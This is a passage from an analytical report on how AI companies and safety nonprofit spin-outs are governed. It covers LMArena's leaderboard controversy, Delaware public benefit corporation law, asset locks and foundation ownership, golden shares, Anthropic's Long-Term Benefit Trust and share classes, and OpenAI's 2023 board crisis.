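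Criticism came at almost the same time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. The site had also quietly retired 205 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

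Private testing can inflate a score because every score contains some luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release gradually correct the error, if the site gives them enough weight.

LMArena, now called Arena, replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It calculated that 50 private tests would raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would then fade. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response had missed the main point, that developers could pick their best result and hide the rest.

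Each side was partly right about the policy. The 2024 rules allowed private tests but did not mention testing many versions of a model at once, which LMArena promised to add. The study covers January 2024 to April 2025. Nearly everything it criticizes happened while LMArena was still a university project funded by gifts, so becoming a company cannot have caused it.

The rules later became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, promised a public list of retired models and all of the voting data behind the ranking, though not all of the conversations. That July the company released 140,000 conversations (LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*). By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction of the data," with no figure. The ranking code was still open, but the policy no longer described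 the whole platform as open source.

Other rules became stricter. Under the April 2026 policy, a model that a developer has tested privately gets only a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after release. Developers who want a place in the ranking before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. But developers can still test several versions in private, which Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to limit. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this and still gives no figure for how much data the company will release.

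The mid-2025 policy already lacked the answer about gifts. By June 2026, Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year from an evaluation service it sells to AI developers and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Some of its customers therefore make the models it ranks. This is the kind of conflict of interest that the gifts-only rule had avoided, though it does not show that any ranking is biased.

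Arena can still plausibly say that it keeps its broad promises from 2025. It changed the ones an outsider could check, such as the share of data it would publish. All of the promises were internal policies, and Arena said in the mid-2025 version that it might modify the policy. If Berkeley had wanted the data releases to continue, it should have asked for a contract before April 2025, while the founders still needed to take the project out of the university.

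### Safety nonprofits that became companies in 2026

More nonprofits are now spinning out projects as companies. Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, describe growing interest in nonprofit spin-outs among their firm's clients. In 2026, the nonprofits doing this included groups devoted entirely to AI safety.

Luthien, a small safety nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation partly because a start-up program it had joined accepts only for-profit companies. It discussed existing grants with each supporter separately. Its charter allows for a director whose job is to guard the mission, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. For now, it relies on the founders' own pledges and on shares that give them seven times the usual votes, and both safeguards depend on the founders continuing to want the same thing.

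Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave its donors more warning. When it launched in 2023 under another nonprofit, it said it might become a public benefit corporation, and that trying to maximize profit from testing would create "obvious perverse incentives." It became one in January 2026 and bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is allowed to put the mission first, and gave that seat to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet.

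Two months earlier it had published something close to the list this section recommends. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes these rules:

- Apollo accepts no work for which the pay depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organizations whose models it tests.
- Staff with a financial interest in such an organization stay out of the test.
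- Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it.
- Apollo never actively trains a model for catastrophically dangerous behavior.

These are all internal policies, and Apollo did not mention them when it announced the new company. It may well intend to keep them all. But the company also has a new business selling tools that monitor AI agents, and it is seeking its first customers among the leading builders and users of those agents. Some of them could be developers whose models it tests.

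The rule about grants and investments does not cover software subscriptions that Apollo sells to a developer it is testing. If Apollo's staff hold shares in Apollo, they would also gain from keeping that customer happy, but the rule about financial interests covers only a stake in the developer. Apollo could add one rule on selling products to a developer it is testing and another on who may work on the test.

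## Choosing a legal form for the new company

The founders of a spin-out choose its legal form when they register it. Apollo, Luthien, Elicit and Discovery Loop, for example, are all public benefit corporations. The form determines what the directors must pursue, who can sue them, and how easily a later owner can undo the arrangement. None of the forms described here requires a company to test a model before releasing it, so founders who want such a rule have to add it themselves.

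### What an ordinary corporation allows

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They may consider other groups' interests only as a means to that end, as the Delaware Court of Chancery restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

If Tarn Bio were an ordinary corporation, its directors could still justify paying for eight weeks of outside testing, since a toxin traced to its model would ruin the company. They would find it harder to justify testing for harms that nobody could trace back to Tarn Bio, because preventing such harms would cost shareholders money and earn them nothing.

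The duty to shareholders matters most when the company is for sale. Once directors decide to sell control, the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, requires them to seek the best price reasonably available. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him unfit to run the site. The directors of a spin-out could face the same choice if a buyer offered a high price but intended to drop outside testing.

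### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Its rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Otherwise, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation.

The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Preventing the misuse of a model would qualify, but so would a much vaguer purpose. Anthropic's charter, which Lévesque quotes, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." A court would probably struggle to say with confidence that any product launch fell outside that wording.

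Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit, without ranking or weighting them. Directors can therefore delay a release to protect people outside the company at shareholders' expense, but they can also go ahead with it. A charter can favor some of these interests over others, as OpenAI's does for decisions about safety.

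The same section gives directors a good deal of protection. They owe no duty to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue them for balancing badly. The law treats a director as having met the duty to shareholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Lawyers call such a rule a *safe harbor*. Owning shares does not by itself make a director conflicted, which matters in a start-up, where founders on the board usually own many of the shares. Failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company shield its directors from paying damages, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

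At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so Tarn Bio could adopt the objective of "sharing protein models responsibly" and measure progress by counting the researchers who use the models.

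Delaware does not require the company to publish this statement or have an outsider check it. Many other states require outside evaluations and public annual reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). A Delaware company can adopt the same rules in its charter or bylaws. A parent that cares about safety should ask for these rules before the separation. They cost the new company little, and without them even a former parent sees the statement only if that parent holds shares.

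Section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a PBC, so an organization like the Tarn Institute cannot merge with its own spin-out. It has to sell or license its work to the company instead, and it can attach conditions to the sale or license.

### Who may sue, with numbers

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, section 367 requires the people suing to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If Tarn Bio has 10 million shares outstanding, they need 200,000, so a group of employees with 150,000 would need another shareholder to join them.

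In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shareholders who sue must own either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 when it listed in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of the 980 million shares in the offering alone would be 19.6 million shares, worth about $1.6 billion.

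For any listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million of stock is less than 2% of the shares, so going public makes it much easier to sue. In a private company, the people suing must hold the full 2%. At a $10 billion valuation, that is about $200 million of stock, and hardly anyone except founders and large investors owns that much. The balancing duty is therefore hardest to enforce against a successful spin-out in the years before it lists, when it is also writing its first rules on testing and release.

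### The first ruling on directors' duties

The shareholders who sued MPower Financing in 2025 easily met the ownership threshold, with nearly 30% of its common stock. MPower is a PBC that lends to international students at US universities. In January 2025 it had to show its lenders $17 million in cash by the end of the month, and it was short. Two funds that held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares offered $20 million in return for the right to convert their debt into shares, at a price eventually set at $2.25 each. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. The deal would give the funds about 85% of the company.

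Three directors with no stake in the deal formed a committee, hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers, and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had asked for a vote, and MPower's chief executive and a company lawyer had recommended one, but the company never held it.

Cook dismissed the case in July 2026. The ruling gives directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) more freedom in a sale. They must balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The duty to get the best price conflicts with that, so it does not bind them. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered what kind of owner Musk would be.

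The shareholders' claim then failed under the safe harbor. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. They argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, but this concerned only the shareholders' money. Cook held that to show the directors had not informed themselves properly, the shareholders also had to address the other two interests. Nor could they win on the "sound judgment" test. Cook read it as barring only corporate waste, where a company gets practically nothing for what it gives up, and MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

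Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no court had given direct guidance on PBCs before that decision. No shareholder is known to have won a suit over the balancing duty.

One defeat for shareholders in a dispute about dilution and price is weak evidence of how a complaint about safety would fare. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, warn against reading too much into it. The shareholders conceded a lot and had not asked to see the company's internal records before suing, and a higher court may disagree. Cook also left open whether courts should examine more closely how reasonably PBC directors balance the three interests when they sell control.

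Still, the safe harbor would protect directors in a safety case too. Suppose shareholders with 3% of Tarn Bio sue because the company released a model after a three-day test. The minutes show that the directors read the consultancy's four-page memo, discussed the danger, and went ahead because a rival was about to launch. The claim would probably fail, because the directors were informed and the company got something in return for the risk. The court would not ask whether eight weeks of testing would have been safer.

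If the directors never saw the memo, the shareholders have a much better case. Even then, a court might only stop the release until the directors had read the memo, and they could then approve the release again.

A specific clause in the charter would be easier for shareholders to enforce than the balancing duty. Suppose Tarn Bio's charter forbids the release of any model until the university laboratory has had the finished version for eight weeks. A shareholder could then ask a court to decide whether the laboratory had it for eight weeks, and it would not matter how carefully the directors had weighed the question. The 2% threshold should not apply, because section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty.

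### Dropping the status

Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the same to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) removed that requirement, and since July 2020 a simple majority of outstanding shares has been enough for either change (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020).

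The same act removed a special right of shareholders who opposed the change, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The right had let them require the company to buy their shares at a value set by a court. Removing it made it cheaper for existing companies to adopt the form, and probably helped the form spread.

It also weakened the position of founders who sell most of their company. In a company with 10 million shares, founders who keep 3.5 million could once block a change of status by themselves. Now they need the holders of another 1.5 million shares to vote with them or not vote. Founders can restore the old protection by writing a two-thirds vote requirement into the charter, provided the requirement also covers mergers and changes of legal form.

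The AI company xAI gave up its status as a *benefit corporation*, apparently without anyone outside the company noticing. Elon Musk had set it up in Nevada, and the state's business register gives its formation date as March 9, 2023 (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Nevada's version of the form committed xAI to a positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, so on paper xAI had accepted stricter rules than Delaware's.

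xAI ended its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays a 2025 CNBC report that revealed the change, based on state records. Before that report, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, a year after the change.

Anyone could have looked up the filing, but nobody had to announce it. A missing annual report might have been a clue, though an outsider could not easily tell whether the report was late or no longer due. By April 2026 xAI was part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026). If xAI had kept its benefit status until then, SpaceX could have decided whether to keep it.

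This evidence does not show whether xAI became less careful after May 2024. But a university or nonprofit that relies on a spin-out's legal status should not expect to be told when that status ends. It can ask for a contract that requires 60 days' notice before any vote to end the status. If it can't get one, it can check the state register every few months.

### Three stronger locks and their price

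PBC status doesn't seem to deter many investors. OpenAI's new form was meant to appeal to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025), though its earlier structure was easy to improve on. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company must balance their interests against its mission. Even so, Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares in its listing. One reason may be that a majority of shareholders can normally remove PBC status. Founders who want a commitment that a majority can't remove have to accept worse terms from investors.

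The United Kingdom offers the *community interest company*, or CIC, which must benefit a community and is subject to an asset lock. It cannot give its assets away or sell them below market value, except to a charity or another asset-locked organization, or for the community's benefit. Ordinary investors can receive no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. If it closes, they get back what they paid in, and anything left goes to another asset-locked organization. Shareholders cannot vote to turn a CIC into an ordinary company. A public regulator reviews each CIC's purpose, receives a yearly report that anyone can read, and can remove directors in serious cases.

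The asset lock on a community interest company (CIC) protects the value of the company's assets, but not necessarily how people use them. A CIC could sell a protein model to an ordinary company at full price. The lock would cover the proceeds, but the buyer could release the model immediately. The CIC's purpose and any testing rule would need separate protection.

The form also rules out most venture capital. If a CIC has £10 million in distributable profits, all its ordinary investors together can receive at most £3.5 million that year. They cannot make up the difference by selling their shares, because a buyer would face the same cap. This may suit a small testing group funded by fees and grants, but it would not suit a company that trains large models. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company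 in that position depends on investors who expect large gains.

*Steward ownership* separates control of a company from the right to its profits. People who work in the company, or others they trust, hold the votes, while investors hold shares that pay a return but give little or no control. An outside foundation holds a special share that lets it veto any sale of the company and any attempt to undo these rules. The German search engine Ecosia, which uses its profits to plant trees, adopted a version of this in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation holding the veto.

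The foundation's veto usually covers only ownership, so the stewards could still cut testing from eight weeks to three days. To prevent this, a spin-out would have to extend the veto to changes in its testing clause and give the foundation a right to see the test results. The foundation would also have to understand the tests and be independent enough to refuse a change.

Investors in a steward-owned company cannot count on a sale to get their money back, so the company often promises to buy back their shares from its profits, up to a fixed multiple of what they paid. That works badly for a venture fund, which expects most of its investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and nine fail. The tenth has to return $100 million for the fund to break even. If that company has capped returns at three times the investment, the fund gets back at most $30 million.

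In *foundation ownership*, a foundation holds enough votes to control the company. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is the best-known example. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes but only about 28% of the shares, because each share in its main class carries ten times as many votes as a share that trades on the stock exchange. The foundation's rules forbid it to sell its shares in that class. The foundation has no shareholders who could overrule it, and a Danish government agency supervises it.

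Shares with extra votes are the easiest of the three locks to combine with raising money. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the foundation keeps a majority of the votes as long as it owns slightly more than one eleventh of all the shares, or about 9.1%. The company can sell the rest. Investors may pay less for them because a rival can't buy the company over the foundation's objection.

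This model poses other problems for a new spin-out. Someone must give the foundation its shares at the start. US tax law also generally penalizes a private foundation that, together with its insiders, owns more than 20% of a business's voting stock. A nonprofit parent that qualifies as a public charity can avoid that limit, so the Tarn Institute might be able to hold the controlling shares itself.

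A foundation also does not always use its power for the public's benefit. In late 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation forced out the chair and most of the independent directors because it wanted a faster commercial recovery. That shows a foundation can replace a board. Whether it would do so over a skipped safety test depends on its purpose, the people who run it, and how much it relies on the company's dividends.

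For a spin-out that needs venture capital, a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a specific testing clause is probably the most realistic choice. The charter can require a two-thirds vote to change that clause and let an outside body veto changes to it. These protections cost investors much less than a cap on their returns would, because they can still sell their shares at any price they can get.

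The table shows what each form provides if the founders add nothing to it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who would learn of a breach | Remedy | Next owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The board and a majority of shares | Shareholders, to protect the value of their shares | Directors, and shareholders who get access to records | A court order or damages | Inherits no duty to the public |
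| Delaware PBC | The board and a majority of shares | Holders of 2% of shares, or of $2 million in stock if that is less and the company is listed | Shareholders, if the board's two-yearly statement reveals it | Usually a court order at most | Bound after a share purchase, until it has the votes to drop the status; not bound after an asset purchase |
| UK community interest company | Shareholders cannot remove the lock; a change of purpose needs the regulator's approval | The regulator | The regulator and readers of the public yearly report | The regulator can remove directors or take the company to court | Bound after a share purchase; a buyer of assets must pay full price but is then free |
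| Steward ownership | The stewards, with the veto holder's consent | The veto holder | The veto holder, if it has a right to information | A veto, backed by a court order | Cannot buy the company without the veto holder's consent |
| Foundation ownership | The foundation, within its own rules | The foundation | Directors whom the foundation chose | A new board | Cannot take control unless the foundation gives it up |

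## Giving an outside body power over the board

Tarn Bio's charter can let an outside body veto changes to its testing clause, but that body has to keep its veto as the company grows. A parent organization usually takes ordinary shares when a project becomes its own company, and its percentage of the company falls each time new shares are sold to investors.

Suppose the Tarn Institute receives 2 million of Tarn Bio's 10 million shares, and an agreement lets it veto changes to the testing clause until its stake drops below 15%. The institute keeps all its shares while Tarn Bio raises money three times, each time issuing enough new shares for the new investors to own a fifth of the company.

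| | Total shares | Institute's shares | Institute's stake | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At separation | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20% | Yes |
| After round one | 12,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 16% | Yes |
| After round two | 15,625,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.8% | No |
| After round three | 19,531,250 | 2,000,000 | 10.24% | No |

Each round leaves the institute with 80% of its previous percentage, so it loses its veto in the second round. To keep the veto, it would have to buy 343,750 of the new shares in that round. If investors value Tarn Bio at $200 million in that round, those shares would cost $4.4 million, more than twice the yearly budget of the institute's safety director. A threshold of 10% would only delay the loss of the veto until the fourth round.

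A *special share* avoids this because its power does not depend on what percentage of the shares it represents, so issuing more shares does not weaken it. The charter creates a class with a single share and gives its holder a particular right, such as choosing three of five directors or blocking changes to the testing clause. Governments call this a golden share. The United States got one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025.

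Delaware law partly protects the holder from losing the right. A charter amendment that would harm the powers of one class of shares needs that class's approval, so the holder of a class's only share can block it. But the charter must extend that protection to mergers, as with a high vote requirement. The company could also get around the share by adding directors, since a right to choose three directors controls a board of five but not a board of nine. The charter should therefore let the holder choose a majority of the board, whatever its size. It should also require the holder's consent before the company sells its models or moves them to a subsidiary.

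### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has the best-known special share in AI. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI in a dispute with its leadership, and said they would put safety first.

Anthropic's founders started with a public benefit corporation. Its 2021 charter committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," according to Willison (2026). A later version replaced that phrase with the current one about humanity's long-term benefit, which shows that a young company can rewrite its purpose.

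In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone, and designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. The LTBT's trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A member of the public would have no obvious way to sue the trustees for neglecting their duties.

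The Class T shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). At first they could elect one of five. That number was due to rise to two in July 2024 and three that November, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

The trust took much longer to use these rights. Its appointees first formed a majority of the serving directors in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, four of them the trust's. Another of its choices, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

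That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive normally had the deciding vote. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the trust was entitled to a majority of the board. Finding a good director takes time, and the trustees may have had sound reasons for waiting. A spin-out can guard against such gaps. Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more than one vote, so the charter could let the remaining outside directors cast the votes of an empty outside seat.

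The trust also had trouble keeping its seats filled. In January 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). By August he had left to become an Anthropic executive, which reduced the trust to three members, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. Still, trustees who might want to work for a company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Barring trustees from joining the company for two years after they leave the trust would remove that reason.

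### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights for its stock market listing in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the listing, including those the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
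|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The LTBT, one share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

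The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders' share alone decides those elections. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects the other four directors, but one of those seats needs additional approval. Without that approval, the trust elects only three directors.

Class F keeps its percentage of the vote because its number of votes grows with Class A's. The founders' single Class F share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A votes, so the founders would still have 50.1% if Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares.

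Without this arrangement, the founders would have had little influence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic a few months before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has also promised to give away 80% of their stock. They can do that and keep control because their company, the Founder LLC, holds the Class F shares regardless of how many Class A shares they keep.

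Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," in a passage that Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprints from Reuters. The founders' voting majority protects the company from shareholders who want faster profits. It also means that outside shareholders could not replace any of the three directors elected by the general vote, even if they all agreed.

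If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the Class A shareholders, including the founders to the extent that they hold Class A shares themselves.

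Class F ends if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and no single group would hold most of the general vote. The trust would keep choosing a majority of the board because its share has no expiry date.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but they have almost no say in these elections because they hold Class N shares. In most start-ups, investors with stakes that large would expect board seats.

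### What the trustees cannot do

The S-1 explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can choose directors, remove them and give advice. The directors supervise the managers, who decide what to train and release.

Suppose the trustees hear on a Monday that Anthropic will release a dangerous model on Friday. They can warn the directors and ask them to intervene. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove the four they elected and appoint others, who would then have to read the evidence, call a meeting and outvote the remaining three. Even determined trustees would struggle to get all of this done in four days.

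It is unclear whether the board itself would decide on such a release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier, interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), did not recall any explicit requirement in the prospectus to refer the question to the directors. The directors could presumably still order managers to stop, since a board has authority over the whole company, but only if someone told them in time.

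According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, or before a majority of Anthropic's shares changed hands. Those are good triggers for a spin-out to copy, because either event could put the technology beyond the trust's reach. A third trigger, the planned release of any model above a set level of capability, would cover the Monday example.

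### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required votes would rise as the trust gained more seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that this could leave the trust with little power against investors, since Anthropic had not published the details.

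An older charter contained some of them. From November 2025, changing the trust's powers in the charter required either 85% of the voting power or 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. But loops found that by October 2026 the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority.

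Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed, and that might restrict whom it can appoint, was also unpublished. Loops hoped that both documents would be published with the listing. Until such documents are public, outsiders can learn the special share's powers from the charter but cannot see what its holder has promised about using them.

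The listing introduced Class E, the employees' stock. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because doing so takes substantial agreement from several parties. Both can be right, since founders and employees who broadly agree might easily do something that would be nearly impossible for outside investors.

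How easy it is to change the trust's powers depends on the exact vote required. In a company with 5,000 employees who have one vote each, a simple majority is 2,501 people. If the threshold is 85%, it takes 4,250, and 751 employees can block the change. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's trust, or copies it, should get the threshold from the charter attached to the final prospectus, not from a summary. They should also check whether dissolving the trust takes the same vote as changing its powers, because a rule may cover only one of these.

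Critics can fairly object that the founders and employees whom the trust is supposed to supervise have the power to end the trustees' control. Both groups also tend to hold stock that rises when a model sells well, so they would have a financial reason to use that power if the trustees held up a profitable release for six months.

But trustees need a check too. Anthropic's trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after telling a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms they can renew indefinitely. As Anthropic (2026) points out, they hold no equity in the company, so they neither profit nor lose money from a bad decision. If three of them became negligent or fell under someone's influence, they could keep themselves and like-minded colleagues in place for decades.

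In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law professors Fried and Reiter (2026) name this problem after the ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a separate board that it could not easily replace. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the separate board's members "could do whatever they wanted," no matter how much it cost Unilever.

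For a safety commitment, that is partly praise, because a body that gives way whenever a decision costs the owner money is useless. But the Ben & Jerry's board was acting on a political question, while an AI trust with equally secure members could make a mistake about a dangerous model. The trust could also do nothing, and a power to overrule its decisions would not fix that.

A spin-out could give oversight to someone with less to gain. Tarn Bio's charter could let a court remove a trustee for neglecting the trust's purpose, and let the university laboratory and the funders bring the case. If the founders insist that employees must be able to overrule the trust, the charter could require a two-thirds vote, a 90-day wait and publication of the trustees' reasons. The wait matters most. OpenAI's board had less than three days to make its case in 2023, whereas a 90-day wait would give staff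 who are angry about a dismissal or a delayed launch time to hear the evidence.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power than Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business through its board. Neither the business's investors nor the staff could vote on who sat on the board, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

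On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, the largest investor. Within three days they named two interim chief executives. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

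Nobody had legally overruled the directors, but the staff and Microsoft could do so in practice because they could take away what the directors controlled. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would still have owned the company, but without the people who could run and improve its models. The same research would have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. The directors could have kept to their decision only by accepting that outcome.

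Employees also had money at stake. They expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the deal. But money only partly explains the revolt. Many employees trusted Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. They could not tell from the board's short public statement alone whether Altman had hidden something dangerous or had merely fallen out with the directors.

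The directors used their strongest power when they dismissed a popular chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last a week. People still dispute the reason for it. Safety concerns reportedly played a part, according to Fortune, but an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. If the review is right, the episode did not directly test whether a board can enforce a safety commitment.

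A board might do better using a smaller power than dismissal. If the directors had ordered a six-week delay to one model, with written reasons, Altman would still have been running the company and few engineers would have resigned. Directors whose only real power is dismissal will tend to put off using it, and by the time they do, the disagreement may be too bitter to contain.

Anthropic's trust would face some of the same pressure. Its directors could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei if all four seats were filled and all four agreed. But Amodei and the other founders would still control the general vote, and many employees joined to work with them. The employees also hold Class E shares, so they might be able to help formally change the trust's powers, which OpenAI's staff could not do.

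Suppliers could add to the pressure, although they have no votes. Some suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to influence the company. Still, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic would owe the same amount even if a long pause cut its revenue.

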